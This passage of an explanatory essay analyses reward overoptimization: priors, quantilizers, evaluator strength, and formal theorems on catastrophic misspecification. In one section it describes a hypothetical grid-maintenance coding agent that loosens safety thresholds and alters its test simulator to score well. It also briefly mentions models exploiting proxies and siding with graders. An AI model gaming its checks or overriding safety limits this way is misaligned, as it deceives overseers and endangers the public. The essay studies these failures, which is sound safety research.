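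*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is less optimistic and argues for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI, because loss of control is irreversible and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point is too strong for the simplest experiments, since Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held well beyond the data they had fitted it to. But they had a gold model to measure against, and their language models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator. Timing also matters, because in the iterated RLHF experiments, a language model that had already learned to exploit a bad proxy did not recover when researchers continued training it on better ones. This supports Cannell's plan to fix the evaluator first, but not the hope that it can always be fixed later.

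### Realistic plans can still be terrible

A prior works well for faces because a realistic picture of a face is usually a good one, but the same isn't true of plans. A prior over what people would do excludes many disasters, but Erdil pointed out that a system confined to it would repeat human mistakes and could never find a plan that nobody would have thought of.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise that ranks the prior's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. It can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the prior. If $q$ is one in 1,000, something people do once in 10,000 cases could happen up to 10% of the time. Erdil worried that building an unrestricted maximizer is something a person might try.

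Cannell suggested a different prior, a planner that would generate whole plans the way a diffusion model generates pictures, by refining noise. It could be trained on data from a learned simulation of the world, so it would not be limited to human ideas. A second network, the evaluator, would recognize good plans and steer the planner towards them. The counterpart of a monstrous face would be an unrealistic plan, which would not work. Cannell compared the dangerous kind of failure to asking for a happy child and getting a highly realistic picture of a corpse. The cause would be an evaluator too weak for the planner or poorly chosen settings, and the remedy would be to improve the planner and evaluator together.

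The experiments support part of this, since priors do prevent gibberish. But an unrealistic plan can still do harm if someone carries out the first half before discovering that the second half is impossible. For example, a city might demolish its only bridge and then learn that nobody can build the replacement.

The picture of the corpse is a bigger problem for Cannell's argument because it shows that a plan can be realistic, score highly and still be terrible. A prior that covers everything physically possible does not make such a plan unlikely, for the same reason that a KL penalty does little to prevent padding. Cannell bases the prior on physical possibility instead of human behavior. This answers the objection that good futures may look nothing like the past, but it gives up much of the protection that made the prior attractive, so almost everything depends on the evaluator.

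Cannell agreed that the evaluator has to keep up with the optimizer, but said that assuming developers would leave it unchanged was a strawman. Erdil replied that people avoid optimizing hard against a fixed discriminator because they know it fails, which was the point of the example. The measurements support a position between the two. Larger reward models, more data and retraining all delay the decline or raise the peak, but some overoptimization remained even after four rounds of retraining with perfect labels.

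Another commenter objected that diffusion is a poor way to find rare, very valuable plans. Tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and concentrates on the most promising, is much better at this, but it also exploits errors in its model of the world. Cannell doubted that tree search would scale to general AI. If developers do use it, the comparison with guided images becomes much weaker.

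### When an agent can change its own score

Unlike an image, an agent can alter the system that scores it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The simulations would reveal the danger, so it also changes the simulator. The agent then scores very well while the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

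This makes the premise about powerful optimizers more worrying, because the agent can create a large error in an evaluator that didn't start with one. Erdil raised the related possibility that an AI trained to act like people might learn to choose actions that merely look human to its judges. Cannell replied in 2022 that nobody had seen this in models trained on Minecraft. The results with o3 make that reply less reassuring, although siding with a grader is still a long way from sabotaging a simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers can patch each failure once they notice it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

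### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues turn that argument into a theorem. A designer gives an agent a proxy reward $\hat r$ that approximates the true reward $r^*$. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two reference points. The higher one is the best result the designer could expect from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or human preferences. For instance, a robot running an untrained network falls over and does no great harm. The lower one is the best result that could be expected from an agent that fully optimizes a reward unrelated to what people want.

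The theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward from optimizing the unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number $p$ is how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about any particular outcome, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over possible environments.

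The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer has to write the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, the designer must identify about a million safe outcomes to have a good chance that one of them is reachable.

The bound is large only if its inputs are extreme. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=10^{-6}$, it is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would not be enough. But reward models usually start from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome and that the designer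 would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Carlsmith asked when and why a slightly wrong utility function stops agreeing with the right one, and this assumption presupposes the disagreement instead of explaining it. Real reward models generalize, as those of Aouad and colleagues did to new prompts.

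A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes that have the same true reward. The factor $1/p$ then depends on how often the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. The agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, so the factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Marklund and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, and the factor stays at 1,000. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes, and the theorem's practical importance depends on where they fall.

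Their last theorem fits the overoptimization curves better. They limit the agent by maximizing

$$\lambda\,E_P[\hat r] - D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ picks evenly among the best uninformed policies. This is the objective of RLHF with a KL penalty, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. They prove that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ do better than an uninformed policy, as long as some of those policies might really be better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. Gold reward follows the same pattern when it first rises above its starting level, but the theorem doesn't tell a developer where to stop.

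Marklund and colleagues note that these results do not directly describe current systems. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a model whose weights are fixed and that does not explicitly optimize an objective over outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. If the designer keeps updating the objective, the designer can give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about preferences from the world around it. Whether this is enough to prevent a catastrophe is an open question.

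### How large a fall would count

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later proposed a scale for separating bad results from catastrophic ones in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The top of the scale is the baseline value $V_\emptyset$, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The bottom is the orthogonal value $V_\perp$, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline value might be that of a city a player has spent years improving, and the orthogonal value that of a world of random blocks or empty air. The orthogonal value is not the worst possible value, since a player with a phobia of spiders would much prefer empty air to a city of giant spiders.

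Rearranging their definition, the degree of catastrophe for a result worth $V$ is

$$\eta = \frac{V_\emptyset - V}{V_\emptyset - V_\perp}.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase has an $\eta$ just above 0, and one that undoes everything people have built has an $\eta$ of 1. If the fragility argument is right, $\eta$ should be close to 1. The scale also avoids a weakness that Marklund and colleagues found in their earlier definition, which relied on a guess about what an agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world.

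One can apply the scale to gold reward by using the unoptimized language model as the baseline and random text as the orthogonal value. A fall from the peak then counts as harm only if gold reward drops below the baseline. In the earlier best-of-n example, gold reward is still far above the baseline at a million samples. In the reinforcement learning example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, it is 0.84 standard deviations below the baseline at 200 nats. If random text scored 10 standard deviations below an ordinary answer, $\eta$ would be about 0.08. The badly overoptimized Reddit summaries were probably worse than that, since they invented facts, but a reader could still learn from one that a man wanted to take up gymnastics and had not started.

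The token search and the image generator rewarded for hard-to-compress pictures both reached the bottom of the scale. But the search had no useful prior, and the generator was rewarded for file size, which has almost nothing to do with what makes a picture good. Neither involved optimizing slightly wrong values from a good starting point, and the losses measured under those conditions are real but partial.

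They might grow with much stronger optimization, but the fitted curves are unreliable that far beyond the data. Gold reward also doesn't measure variety, so it could not reveal the loss in Yudkowsky's boredom example. Researchers would have to score a whole collection of outputs to detect that kind of loss, as Dhariwal and Nichol did when they measured the recall of their image generators.
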